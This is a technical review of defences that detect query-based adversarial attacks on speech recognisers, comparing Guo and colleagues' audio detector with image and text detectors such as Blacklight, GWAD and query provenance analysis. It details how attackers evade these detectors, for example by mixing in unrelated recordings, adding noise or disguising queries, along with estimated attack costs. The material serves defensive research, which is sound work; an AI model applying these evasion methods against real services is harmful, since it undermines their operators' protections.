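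Guo and colleagues think the noise fills the silent stretches and adds peaks to the fingerprint. But extra peaks help only if they fall in the same places in successive queries. If the detector generates new noise for every query, the new peaks should mostly fall in different places, so it is unclear why the queries would become more alike. If it adds the same noise every time, the peaks will match, but so will those of harmless recordings with pauses in the same places.

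For example, suppose two unrelated speech recordings have 100 peaks each and share 10 of them by chance, for a similarity of 0.1. If identical noise gives them another 20 shared peaks, the similarity rises to 0.3, which is above the lower of the two thresholds, 0.2074. A customer whose recordings all resembled each other this much would set off a false alarm.

The detector therefore needs a new threshold for the noisy recordings. Guo and colleagues recommend recalculating the threshold whenever the collection of recordings changes, but they don't report a new threshold or a false-positive rate for this experiment. So part of the rise from 87.31% to 93.69% could be due to higher scores for all recordings, including harmless ones. Running harmless speech through the noisy version of the detector would show whether this is the case.

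The paper also calls the result of over 90% "accuracy", which is misleading because accuracy normally includes the harmless cases that a detector gets right. The DSR is calculated only from attack queries, so a detector that flagged every block would have the highest possible DSR.

### The length of the recording

Guo and colleagues found that when the carrier was shorter than 3.19 seconds, the recogniser made more errors on the attacker's command and the success rate fell. Above 3.19 seconds, every attack succeeded and the transcript matched the command exactly. The time needed to build an adversarial example grew in proportion to the carrier's length. They concluded that three to four seconds gives an attacker the best balance between success rate and construction time, and cut their music clips to that length.

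The discussion of CommanderSong gives a slightly different minimum, four seconds. The exact limit probably depends on the command, because a full sentence takes longer to say than a short phrase like "open the door", which takes about a second.

Guo and colleagues argue that longer recordings make detection easier because they have richer fingerprints, but their experiments can't confirm this. The music clips are all about the same length. The speech recordings vary more, but there are no separate results for short and long ones.

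Simple statistics give the argument some support. Suppose a four-second clip has 40 peaks, a 40-second clip has 400, and each peak has an 80% chance of staying in place between two attack queries. The average similarity is 0.8 for both lengths, but the standard deviation is √(0.8 · 0.2 / 40) = 0.063 for the short clip and 0.02 for the long one. If unrelated clips share 10% of their peaks by chance, their scores have standard deviations of 0.047 and 0.015. A chance similarity of 0.3 would then be about four standard deviations above the average for short clips and 13 for long ones. The service could therefore use a lower threshold for longer recordings without causing more false alarms.

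The extra peaks in a longer recording help detection only if the fingerprint keeps them. Guo and colleagues turn every recording into a vector of fixed length. If their program keeps only the first few hundred peaks, later peaks don't affect the score. If it instead divides the whole recording into a fixed number of cells, each cell in a longer recording covers more time, and unrelated recordings share more cells by chance.

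Longer carriers could also help the detector when the attacker changes only part of the audio, as in Yuan and colleagues' 20-second clips. In a four-second clip, the command can take up most of the recording and leave few peaks unchanged. The clips in Guo and colleagues' tests may therefore be harder to match than the longer songs an attacker might post online.

Attacks on long carriers take more time, possibly only because each step has more sound to process. If they also make more queries, the detector gets more checks, but Guo and colleagues measured only the time.

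### Which attacks and recordings the results cover

CommanderSong, the masking attack and the DeepSpeech attack would normally run on the attacker's own computer, so the results for these three don't show how many real attacks a service would catch. The queries in a real black-box attack might also differ from those in these tests. In a gradient search, each version follows directly from the last, but an attacker who has to estimate the gradient also sends test copies with random changes. These copies could be more or less alike than the steps of the search, depending on how large the changes are.

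Devil's Whisper is the only one of the four attacks designed to query commercial services. It is also the shortest, with two checks per attack, so the detector has the fewest chances to catch the attack in the most realistic test. Guo and colleagues surveyed 12 attacks but left out those without public code. They argue that most of the others build on the four they tested. That argument is less convincing for Occam, which searches without gradients. Nobody has measured how many of the detector's 400 checks would detect Occam.

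Each test also used the threshold set for the type of recording being tested, which assumes the defender knows whether the attacker chose music or speech. Guo and colleagues suggest telling the two apart automatically, for example by rhythm and changes in loudness, or lowering the threshold, but they tested neither option. Some recordings contain both, such as a podcast with background music.

The thresholds are uncertain. The one for music, for example, depends on only about ten clips that exceed it. If those clips were independent, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.17%. The actual range is wider because the clips overlap and several may come from the same song.

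The speech threshold is probably based on even less data. The training part of Mini-LibriSpeech contains about five hours of speech, or about 1,500 recordings if they average 12 seconds each, and 0.1% of that is one or two recordings. A single unusual reader could have shifted the threshold noticeably. Guo and colleagues also didn't check the false-positive rate on recordings they hadn't used to set the thresholds.

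### No replication so far

No later study appears to have repeated these experiments or tested a query memory on speech or speaker recognition. Researchers still work on the method for images, where Lee and colleagues tested a new detector in 2026.

*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack on speaker verification, which generates synthetic voices and uses the system's similarity scores to bring them closer to the victim's. One version needs about 500 queries. Another uses only 50, doesn't adjust them to the system's responses, and succeeds up to 91.65% of the time. According to the paper, FakeBob needs 10,000 queries or more.

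The 50-query version of the attack wouldn't fill a memory of 75 queries. The 500-query version would fill it six times, but the attacker changes the voice between queries, which may move the spectral peaks too much for Guo and colleagues' fingerprint to match them. Hwang and colleagues discuss detecting synthetic speech and checking that a live person is speaking as possible defences. In their small experiment, one synthetic-speech detector flagged their recordings less often than those from a standard text-to-speech system.

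They also report that by early 2025 the major commercial providers had restricted or banned academic tests of their speaker verification systems, and that they asked for permission without success. Repeating Guo and colleagues' work wouldn't require such access. Three of the four attacks run on Kaldi, Lingvo or DeepSpeech, which researchers can install themselves, and the original music clips are available online. A replication could run the same attack on both music and speech, vary the carrier's length, and report how many attacks went undetected.

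## Experiments on images and text, and what carries over to sound

Researchers have tested query memories far more on image classifiers than on speech recognisers, and Guo and colleagues based much of their plan on that work. Images are easier to handle because a classifier usually receives pictures of one fixed size and returns one label from a fixed list. Recordings vary in length and can start a moment earlier or later, and a speech recogniser turns them into free text. Nobody appears to have run any of the image detectors on sound, so any claim about how well they would work there is an inference from their designs and from tests of audio fingerprints.

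### A learned measure of resemblance

Chen and colleagues protected a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Their detector passes every query through an encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of 256 numbers. They started from a small network that already classified the pictures, replaced its last layer and trained it further on pairs. Let e₁ and e₂ be the lists for a picture and an altered copy of it, and e₃ and e₄ those for two unrelated pictures. The training minimised

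|e₁ − e₂|² + max(0, 10 − |e₃ − e₄|²)

The first term pulls altered copies of a picture together, and the second pushes unrelated pictures apart, but only until they are √10 (about 3.2) from each other. The altered copies included shifted, rotated, cropped, brightened and noisy ones, so the encoder learned to ignore those changes.

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest stored queries from the same account and raises an alarm if their mean distance from the new query is below a threshold. The number 50 comes from the same kind of curve that Guo and colleagues used to choose 75.

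The team ran two attacks that use only the model's output label. NES estimates gradients from randomly perturbed copies of the input. The Boundary Attack starts with an image that already has the target label and moves it toward the original while keeping that label.

| Attack | Average queries | Alarms | Queries per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51.0 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 51.1 |

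Both attacks succeeded every time, because the experiment let them continue after each alarm. If a service closed the account at every alarm, the attack that needed fewer accounts would still use nearly 300 to produce one adversarial image.

The last column shows how thorough the detection was. If the detector empties its memory after every alarm, it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. By Guo and colleagues' formula, the detection success rate is 98% for both attacks, while their audio detector reached only 82.5% to 84.7% on three of the four attacks it was tested against.

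A likely reason for this gap is that the image attacks' queries were extremely close together. With its standard settings, NES sent test copies about 0.032 away from the current picture, measured on raw pixels. When Chen and colleagues tried a version of their detector that compares raw pixels, its threshold was 5.069, about 160 times that distance. The nearest-neighbour rule can't explain the gap, because a memory that has just refilled holds exactly 50 queries. The mean over the 50 nearest is then a mean over the whole memory, much as in the audio detector.

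A sound version would need an encoder trained on the changes that recordings undergo, such as delays, compression, background noise and echo. Neural audio fingerprints are already trained this way, and one of them, GraFPrint, was the most robust to noise and echo in Altwlkany and colleagues' tests on speech. Such a network produces one list of numbers for each short stretch of sound, so a longer recording produces more lists. To compare recordings of different lengths, the detector could match each stretch of the shorter one with the most similar stretch of the longer one and average the distances. This would also handle delays, but each comparison would take more computation.

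### Matching fragments exactly

Blacklight gives up the learned encoder and the separate accounts. It compares each query with those of all customers, and needs a fingerprint that it can look up quickly. For a small colour picture, which consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255, the detector in *Blacklight* works like this:

1. It adds a secret offset to each value, wraps the result round at 255, divides by 50 and rounds down. Each position in the picture has its own random offset. If a value is 120 and its offset 97, the sum is 217 and the result is 4.
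2. It writes the results in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping fragments.
3. It turns each fragment into a number with a secret one-way hash. The same fragment always gives the same number, but a fragment with a single different value gives an unrelated one, and nobody can work backwards from the number to the fragment.
4. It sorts the numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
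5. It flags the query if any earlier fingerprint shares more than 25 of the 50.

Sorting by hash picks fragments in a way that looks random to an attacker but is the same every time, so two similar pictures keep mostly the same fragments. The service then refuses to answer a flagged query. It doesn't have to close any account, and an attacker gains nothing by opening a new one.

The rounding absorbs small changes. If an attacker raises the value in the example from 120 to 123, the sum becomes 220 and the result is still 4. In general, a change of d levels alters the rounded value with a probability of about d/50. A fragment survives only if all 20 of its values do, so if each value changes independently with probability c, the share of surviving fragments is

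(1 − c)²⁰

A change of one level to every value gives c = 0.02 and leaves 67% of the fragments intact, or about 33 of the 50 hashes. A change of three levels leaves 29%, or about 15 hashes, and the detector misses the match. The number of matching hashes falls to the detection threshold at a change of about 1.7 levels. The attacks in the paper's tests could alter a picture by about 13 levels in total, so Blacklight would miss many pairs of queries from the same attack. It still works because most attacks send at least some queries that differ from each other by much less than this limit.

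The team tested eight attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It ran each attack 1,000 times on each of the first three datasets and 500 times on ImageNet, with up to 100,000 queries per run. Blacklight detected every run. The first alarm came after an average of two to eight queries for seven of the attacks and 18 to 42 for the Boundary Attack, which the team attributed to that attack's slower progress towards the original picture. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded. Some attacks would mostly have failed anyway. Without any defence, one version of NES reached its goal in only 1% of runs on handwritten digits.

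Blacklight also detected every run of Sparse-RS, an attack that changes only a small patch of the image. CommanderSong similarly alters a few seconds in the middle of a song, so a fingerprint made of local fragments should work well against it.

### Three attacks on text

*Blacklight* also adapts the detector to text. Text is more like sound than images are, because sentences vary in length and inserting a word shifts everything after it. The text version replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then rounds the numbers, slides a window over them and hashes each window, as before.

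On film reviews from the website IMDB, it caught three attacks after an average of two queries:

| Attack on text | Queries needed without a defence | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 537 | 99.7% |
| TextFooler | 669 | 99.7% |
| Hard Label | 4,642 | 99.9% |

The false-positive rate was 0.49%. Attacks on text usually change only a few words, so most fragments stay the same even without rounding. Adding a faint disturbance to a whole recording changes every number in it. The text results are therefore more informative about variable length than about the noise that a sound version would have to tolerate.

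### Fragments of sound

If Blacklight were applied directly to the sound wave, a simple delay would defeat it. Each position has its own secret offset, so starting the recording one sample later combines every value with a different offset and changes nearly all the hashes. Using one secret offset for all positions, or one per frequency band in a spectrogram, would let fragments keep their hashes wherever they occur. The fourth step already suits sound because it chooses fragments by their hash, not by their place in the recording.

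Silence would cause false matches because, after rounding, two silent stretches give identical fragments even if the recordings have nothing else in common. *Blacklight* had the same problem with the large black backgrounds of handwritten digits, and lengthened the window from 20 values to 50. Pauses in speech can last thousands of samples, so a sound version would do better to discard silent fragments than to lengthen the window.

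Wang's pairs of spectral peaks would be more natural fragments. Each pair is local, doesn't depend on its position in the recording and is already encoded as a number. The detector could apply a secret one-way hash to every pair, keep 50 and look them up as before. A pair matches only if both its peaks stay in place, so about 71% of the peaks must stay for half the pairs to match. In Altwlkany and colleagues' tests on speech, audfprint, which uses peaks, had a hit rate well above half at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB but only about a third at 5 dB. Requiring half the hashes to match might therefore be about right for faint disturbances but too strict for loud ones like CommanderSong's.

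The fingerprint keeps only 50 fragments however long the recording is, and an hour of sound has 900 times as many fragments as a four-second clip. If an attacker repeatedly alters four seconds of the same hour-long recording, almost all 50 will match, but probably none will if the same four seconds appear in otherwise different hour-long recordings. A separate fingerprint for every few seconds would detect the repeated four seconds in both cases, though it would also match all podcast episodes that open with the same tune.

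### One detector, three sets of results

Two later papers ran Blacklight again to compare it with detectors of their own. They are by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense*, and by Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. All three teams used CIFAR-10 and measured the share of attack queries that Blacklight flagged:

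| Attack | *Blacklight* | Li and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 98–99% | 97% | 99.96% |
| HSJA | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| QEBA | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| SurFree | 97% | 7% | 99% |
| Boundary Attack | 64% | 21% | 24% |

The results agree closely for NES, HSJA and QEBA, which all estimate gradients from nearby test copies. They differ enormously for SurFree, which doesn't.

The length of the attacks may be part of the reason. In the 2024 tests, any wrong label counted as success for SurFree, which needed 167 queries on average. The *Blacklight* team required a particular label, which took about 1,400 queries, and Park and colleagues used sequences of 100,000 attack queries. Such long attacks probably use most of their queries for tiny refinements, which are easy to match. Length doesn't explain the results for the Boundary Attack, which Blacklight also detected poorly in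 the long sequences.

The same could happen with speech. Guo and colleagues' test on the DeepSpeech attack covers 1,000 steps, many of which make an already successful recording quieter. An attacker who stops at the first success would send fewer queries, and those might lie further apart.

### Following the links between queries

Li and colleagues keep the fingerprints of earlier detectors and change how the detector combines the matches. Their method, query provenance analysis, links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is below a minimum. It starts from 1,000 harmless pictures and sets the minimum so that 90% of the similarities among them fall below it. The links gradually join related queries into groups. The score of a group is the sum of the similarities along its links:

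group score = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ

A sum works better here than a mean. Suppose an attacker keeps every similarity down to 0.4. After 20 queries, the group has 19 links and a score of 7.6, while two harmless pictures with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.9. With a mean, the attacker's group would score only 0.4, and the harmless pair would look more suspicious.

The detector then looks for groups with unusually high scores. It uses Grubbs's test, which measures how far the largest value in a sample is from the average:

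G = (largest score − mean score) / standard deviation

A group is an outlier if G exceeds a critical value (the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round). A neural network then examines the shape of each outlying group with more than 15 queries. Attacks that estimate gradients tend to produce a recognisable tree, with a burst of test copies around one query, a step forward and another burst. Harmless queries that happen to be similar should form less regular groups.

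The tests covered six attacks and four image datasets, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. On average, the detector flagged 96% of the attack queries, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA, another image detector. It flagged 0.04% of harmless queries and raised its first alarm after about 20 attack queries. The shape of the groups mattered a great deal. In a separate test with HSJA, removing the neural network raised the false-positive rate from zero to 5.29%.

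Li and colleagues trained the network on five sequences from each attack algorithm, so their tests show how well it recognises familiar kinds of attack but provide little evidence about new ones. Training a similar network for sound would require collecting examples of real query-based attacks on speech systems. An evolutionary search like Occam, which varies a population of recordings, could produce groups of queries with a very different shape from those of a gradient search. PhantomSound reuses each gradient estimate for several steps, which should make its bursts of queries less frequent.

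Attacks that move slowly from one recording to another lower the mean in Guo and colleagues' detector. Linking neighbours would help against these attacks because each query in a group only has to resemble one earlier query. The method would work with peak pairs or a neural fingerprint, and with recordings of any length, as long as the fingerprint gives a similarity for any two. However, a customer who uploads fifty episodes of one podcast would also create a large group with a high score. The neural network would have to learn that such a group is harmless, so its training examples should include many recordings from the same person.

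### The angle between successive changes

GWAD, a detector by Park and colleagues, measures how queries change from one to the next instead of how similar they are. For three successive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, the changes are x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. GWAD calculates the cosine of the angle between these two changes, which the paper calls delta similarity.

Gradient estimation gives this angle a predictable value. Let x be the attacker's current picture, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be random patterns of the same strength. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random patterns are almost exactly at right angles to each other. HSJA sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, so the changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. All the products of different patterns are close to zero, which leaves

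cosine = −|u|² / (√2 · |u| · √2 · |u|) = −0.5

The version of NES in this paper sends x + u₁, then x − u₁, then x + u₂. The changes are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂, and the cosine is

−2|u|² / (2|u| · √2 · |u|) = −0.707

The picture x cancels out in both cases, so the result doesn't depend on what the picture shows. In the paper's measurements, attacks produced sharp spikes at values like these, while the cosines of harmless pictures were widely spread. GWAD makes a histogram of the last 256 cosines and uses a small neural network to classify it as an attack or not.

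After training on CIFAR-10, GWAD recognised at least 99.4% of the histograms from six attacks on an ImageNet classifier. It also detected QEBA and SurFree every time, although neither was in its training data. Its false alarm rate was at most 0.03% on shuffled images from three standard datasets, but rose to 17.99% on nearly identical film frames. Services that receive successive pieces of one long recording may therefore also get more false alarms.

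The method may have more trouble with sound, because ordinary recordings could produce the same spike as HSJA. A sound wave swings above and below zero, so the waves of two unrelated recordings are themselves almost at right angles. If a, b and c are the strengths of three such recordings, measured as vector lengths, the cosine is

−b² / (√(a² + b²) · √(b² + c²))

If the recordings have equal amplitude, this value is −0.5. Many customers submit recordings at a similar volume, and some software adjusts volume automatically, so a run of unrelated clips of equal length could look like a gradient search. The value is −0.8 if the middle recording has twice the amplitude of the others, and −0.2 if it has half.

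The detector could also measure the size of the changes. The change between two unrelated recordings is larger than either recording, while the change between attack queries is usually a small fraction of the size of a recording. Park and colleagues describe an optional filter that would serve the same purpose by first removing queries unlike any recent ones.

Subtraction also requires perfect alignment. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by one sample at 16,000 samples per second and subtracting it from the original leaves a difference with 39% of the tone's amplitude, while a disturbance at an SNR of 20 dB has only 10%. Queries that an attacker uploads as files will normally stay aligned, but recordings played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone won't. Working with spectrogram magnitudes would reduce the problem, but magnitudes don't add the way sound waves do, so the angles would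 no longer hold exactly.

### Scores that drift, and transcripts that don't

Slowly changing answers are the extra evidence in Lee and colleagues' detector. It first collects similar queries by a method close to Blacklight's, with coarser rounding and a single secret offset for the whole picture. The Ljung–Box test, which the detector then applies to the scores for the first query's label, combines the correlations between values that are one place apart, two places apart and so on:

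Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rⱼ² / (n − j), summed over j = 1, …, h

Here n is the number of scores, rⱼ is the correlation between scores j places apart, and h is the largest distance considered. A large Q means the scores follow a pattern over time.

For each of five attacks, the team mixed the first 50 queries of 20 attack runs with 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The detector found nearly all the attack queries. Of the queries it flagged, none were harmless on CIFAR-10 and 6% were harmless on ImageNet. It raised its first alarm within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In another test, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones, which included camera stills and noisy copies of a single picture.

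The test has little margin for attacks that leave weaker patterns. With sequences of 15 queries, it caught every attack at a p-value threshold of 0.025, but only 73% at 0.015 and 52% at 0.01. Its success with noisy copies also has a downside, because an attacker who estimates a gradient sends random variations of one input too. With the settings that Chen and colleagues used, NES sends about 200 queries before each step, and its scores should show little trend for most of that time. Lee and colleagues didn't include NES among the five attacks they tested.

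A speech recogniser has no fixed list of labels, so a version for sound needs a different series of numbers. The closest equivalent is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the first query's transcript, given the audio of each later query. If the first transcript was "hello darling" and the attacker is working towards "open the door", this probability should gradually fall. Recognisers like DeepSpeech can calculate it from the character probabilities in each frame. The service would use the logarithm, because the probability of a whole sentence is tiny. It could do all this internally and return only text to the customer.

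A detector outside the recogniser would have only the transcripts. It could count the characters that differ from the first transcript, but this count may stay the same through dozens of queries and then jump. If all 15 values are equal, their variance is zero and the correlations in the formula are undefined. The detector would have to wait for the transcript to change, and a short attack might be nearly over by then.

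### How soon the alarm could come

Speech attacks have become shorter, so the number of queries a detector needs could decide whether it is useful at all.

| Detector | Earliest possible alarm | Average in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 2nd query | 2–8 queries; 18–42 for the Boundary Attack |
| Lee and colleagues | 15th query | About 20 on CIFAR-10, 45 on ImageNet |
| Query provenance analysis | 16th query | 20 queries |
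| Chen and colleagues | 51st query | 51 queries |
| Guo and colleagues (sound) | 75th query | Not given |
| GWAD | 258th query | Not given |

GWAD needs 258 queries to fill its first histogram because each cosine involves three of them. The trial stage of Devil's Whisper uses about 100 queries, so it would end before that point, and an untargeted PhantomSound attack of 300 queries would be 86% complete. Query provenance analysis could respond to PhantomSound after about 7% of the attack if it worked as quickly on sound as on images.

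These detection speeds may not carry over to sound, since they depend on thresholds that suit pictures. Harmless recordings from one customer often share a voice, a microphone and a room, so keeping false alarms down could require a stricter threshold or more matching queries. An alarm after two queries would also be hard to justify for a service where people upload the same file twice.

### Compression and rooms

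Compression affects an exact hash more than a fingerprint that counts partial matches. MP3 compression at 128 kbit/s changes about 8% of the bits in Haitsma and Kalker's fingerprint, which their method tolerates easily. If a sound version of Blacklight hashed those bits in fragments of 20, only 0.92²⁰, or 19%, of the fragments would stay unchanged, assuming the errors are independent. Shorter fragments would stay unchanged more often but would also match more unrelated recordings. Compression is less of a problem when an attacker sends every query in the same format, since the detector then compares compressed copies with one another. Even so, a service should convert all recordings to one format and sampling rate before it computes any fingerprint.

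Room acoustics matter when an attacker searches by playing recordings to a voice assistant, because each query reaches the service with slightly different background noise, and moving the loudspeaker changes the echo. With echo, audfprint's hit rate on speech was far too low for a rule that requires half the fingerprint to match, although linking queries into groups might still work with a lower minimum match. GraFPrint did much better with echo, so a neural fingerprint is the better starting point for voice assistants. For a service that receives uploaded files, peak pairs may be good enough and would take less computation.

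## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

Almost all the detection rates so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Some attackers will find out that a service uses a detector and change their queries to avoid it. Guo and colleagues tested their audio detector against two such changes: adding noise to the queries and mixing in unrelated recordings.

### Noise loud enough to hide the trail

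In the first test, the attacker added random noise to each query to disturb its fingerprint. When the noise was louder than the recording (an SNR below 0 dB), the two attacks on music almost never succeeded. With fainter noise, both the attacks and the detector succeeded more often. Above about 25 dB, the attacks worked as well as they did without the noise, and the detector still recognised them. On speech, moderate noise raised the detection success rate (DSR), as it did when the defender added the noise.

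Guo and colleagues conclude that noise strong enough to defeat the detector also defeats the attack. Their argument is convincing for very loud and very faint noise, but less so between 0 and 25 dB. They say no attacker would accept 0 dB because listeners would notice, yet CommanderSong's disturbance was already at 7.38 dB when the detector raised its first alarm.

Random noise is also an easy test for a fingerprint made of spectral peaks. Wang had shown 20 years earlier that such fingerprints survive the noise of a busy pub. An attacker who knows how the fingerprint works has no reason to add noise at random.

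### Unrelated recordings in the memory

In the second test, the attacker mixed unrelated recordings into the sequence to lower the average similarity. The table shows the DSR for different shares of unrelated recordings in the memory:

| Attack | 0% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong (music) | 98.00% | 98.00% | 76.20% | 76.20% | 5.44% |
| Devil's Whisper (music) | 84.74% | 79.66% | 57.20% | 33.47% | 0.00% |
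| Masking attack (speech) | 84.00% | 84.00% | 84.00% | 84.00% | 3.00% |
| DeepSpeech attack (speech) | 82.50% | 81.75% | 81.00% | 80.25% | 0.00% |

The averaging rule explains the sudden collapse. Let q be the share of unrelated recordings, and let a and b again be the scores of a near-duplicate and an unrelated recording. With equal weights, the earlier condition for an alarm becomes

q < (a − τ) / (a − b)

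The mean falls steadily as q grows, but this doesn't affect the alarm until the mean reaches the threshold τ, after which every check fails.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how similar the attack queries were. If b is 0.1, a collapse between 50% and 60% means that a was about 0.53 to 0.63 for music and 0.31 to 0.37 for speech. The lower values for speech fit the idea that pauses contain few stable peaks. Detection on music declined more gradually, perhaps because the altered copies of some songs matched better than those of others. The weights, which Guo and colleagues introduced to discount unrelated entries, didn't prevent the collapse.

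The test may also have been easier for the detector than real use would be. An unrelated recording doesn't match anything in the detector's memory, so checking one should not raise an alarm. If half the checks had been on unrelated recordings, the DSR for the masking attack couldn't have stayed at 84%. The team therefore probably checked only real attack queries. A service doesn't know which queries belong to an attack, so it would have to check all of them.

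Guo and colleagues count the extra queries as a disadvantage for the attacker. When extra queries make up 60% of the total, the attacker sends 2.5 times as many queries as before and still can't be sure of success. But the added expense is small for a short attack. At Google's price, a Devil's Whisper attack with five-second queries would cost $0.75 instead of $0.30, and even Occam would cost only $150 instead of $60.

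Park and colleagues ran a similar test on GWAD, their image detector, which uses the angles between successive changes. GWAD detected every attack until there were 1.5 unrelated queries for each attack query, also a 60% share. Detection fell to about 80% at two to one and to almost nothing at ten to one. They then added a filter that compares each query with the previous 100 and drops it if it resembles none of them. With the filter, GWAD detected more than 99% of the attacks at ten to one.

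An audio detector could use a similar filter before it averages the scores. The filter might work less well on audio, because similar harmless recordings from one customer could pass it.

### Stronger attacks that nobody has tried on the audio detector

Guo and colleagues name two stronger kinds of informed attack but leave both to future work. One takes the fingerprint into account while building the recording, and the other copes better with the randomness that added noise introduces into the search. Their claim that the detector "remains robust" therefore applies only to the two tests above, and it holds for the second only when unrelated recordings make up half the memory or less.

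An earlier, more optimistic version of the paper reported that simple changes to a recording, such as a shift in time, volume or pitch, had no significant effect on the transcript, and concluded that adapting an attack to the detector would be difficult. The result suggests the opposite, because a change that preserves the transcript is useful to an attacker if it also alters the fingerprint, and fingerprints based on peaks are sensitive to shifts in pitch and possibly in time. The paper doesn't report how these changes affected detection.

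### Informed attackers and image detectors

Chen and colleagues tested their image detector against attackers who disguised each query in a way that usually preserved its label. They counted the alarms during each successful attack, because every alarm would cost the attacker an account:

| Attack | Success rate | Average alarms |
|---|---|---|
| NES with simple disguises | 0–55% | 119–504 |
| NES with disguises from a neural network | 76% | 97 |
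| Boundary Attack, disguised | 2–61% | 240–473 |
| Attack using a local copy of the model | 14% | 82 |

The detector therefore raised about a hundred or more alarms in nearly every case. The attack with the fewest alarms was also easier, since any wrong label counted as success.

These tests also show the value of a learned similarity measure. When the team compared raw pixels instead, the neural network's disguises set off only 12 alarms, and the stronger simple disguises set off 60 to 88, compared with 375 to 504 under the learned measure. A learned audio fingerprint might have a similar advantage over spectral peaks.

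Chen and colleagues also estimated how much money or time an attacker would need to avoid every alarm, assuming the attacker somehow knew when one was coming and could replace the stored queries first. If the service kept 10,000 queries per account, their most effective attack would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without the detector. If it kept queries for 100 hours, the attack would take more than a year. Guo and colleagues' detector gives much less protection of this kind because it stores only 75 queries, which an attacker can replace with 75 harmless ones.

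The estimate depends on keeping the encoder secret. An attacker learns at most about 5.6 bits of information about it from each closed account, by the team's calculation. The team suggests waiting before closing an account, so the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm. They expect an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn the encoder this way.

*Blacklight* reports even better results. It tests an attacker who first tries to work out the detector's settings and then alters each query accordingly. This attacker succeeded in at most 25% of attempts when the detector had no secret random offset, and never within 100,000 queries when it had one. Even when the attacker knew the exact settings, apart from the secret values, no attack succeeded. The queries got past the detector, but only with changes so large that the answers no longer helped the search.

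All the success rates in this test are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on 20 attempts. Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

Blacklight detected fewer attacks when the attacker could change the image more. At four times the usual limit, it detected only 40% of attacks for two of the five methods tested. Lowering the number of matching hashes required from 25 to 15 increased detection to 95% for one of these methods but didn't help with the other, and it raised the false-positive rate to 0.74%. This matters for audio because attackers who hide commands in songs often accept a fairly loud disturbance.

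The team also considered an attacker who stops at every refusal and waits for the service to clear its memory. With a reset every 24 hours, the fastest attack took 1,092 days. The team still calls the detector "not future-proof" because an attack that doesn't need similar queries would evade it.

Later defence papers report that newer attacks got past these detectors. In tests by Li and colleagues, average success rates were 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. Park and colleagues found rates of 71% to 100%, and *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents another image detector, reports 37% to 100%.

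### The replies

Li and colleagues think the earlier detectors failed because they compared each query with only its closest match, and because their refusals revealed the threshold. Provenance analysis, which adds up the similarities across a group of linked queries, reduced the average success rate of the newer attacks to 4.08%.

Two other detectors did about as well. In Park and colleagues' tests, GWAD stopped three of four such attacks completely, and the fourth succeeded 5% of the time. The detector in *AdvQDet* stopped all six attacks that its designers tried, after an average of three queries or fewer.

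These results are encouraging, but the attacks were built to evade older detectors. Provenance analysis and GWAD rely on different signs, so an attack designed to evade a similarity threshold tests them only partially. Blacklight's designers had also reported no successful attacks, but someone later built one that worked. Park and colleagues tested their own detector with unrelated queries, which defeated it until they added the filter.

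A 2026 study examined several image detectors, including some whose designers had claimed 100% robustness. It found some weaknesses that the detectors shared and others specific to one design, and its new attack substantially reduced detection. The study also tested random input changes as a further defence. Randomly cropping each image and scaling it back to its original size cut attack success by at most 26.5%, so this defence can only supplement a detector.

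Random changes work well with a query memory because they make small differences between answers unreliable. Suppose they add an error with standard deviation σ to each score. An attacker who compares two queries a distance h apart then estimates the slope with an error of about

√2 · σ / h

The attacker can reduce the error by increasing h, but the queries are then further apart and approximate the slope at one point less accurately. The attacker can also repeat the comparison n times and average the results, which divides the error by √n. Reducing the error to a tenth this way takes 100 times as many queries, and these are nearly identical, so the query memory should detect them easily.

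A speech service could cut a few milliseconds from the start of each recording or change its speed very slightly before transcribing it. The service should compute the fingerprint first, so that these changes don't make similar queries look different. Nobody appears to have tested such changes together with a memory of past audio queries. If small changes rarely affect the transcript, as Guo and colleagues found, ordinary customers would lose little accuracy. But an attacker who sees only the transcript would also notice little difference, so the benefit may be smaller than for images.

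### Whether a fingerprint is secure in itself

Guo and colleagues' argument that a detector without a neural network is harder to attack is weak. The detector is meant to stop attackers who search for adversarial examples without access to the recogniser's gradients, and the same kind of search could work against a fingerprint. Most of the fingerprint's steps are also ordinary arithmetic, for which an attacker can calculate or approximate gradients. Guo and colleagues themselves assume this is possible when they suggest an attack that takes the fingerprint into account.

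Researchers have shown that small changes to a song can stop a music fingerprinting system from finding it in a database, even though the song still sounds much the same to a listener. A fingerprint that survives accidental noise can therefore still fail against deliberate changes.

Evading a query memory is harder than hiding one song, however, because the attacker needs a long series of queries that don't match one another well, rather than a single altered copy that doesn't match the original. The attacker must also still be able to learn from the answers how to improve the recording. These two aims can conflict, as in the Blacklight test with known settings. The audio detector makes evasion somewhat easier because it uses the average similarity, which can stay low even if a few queries match closely.

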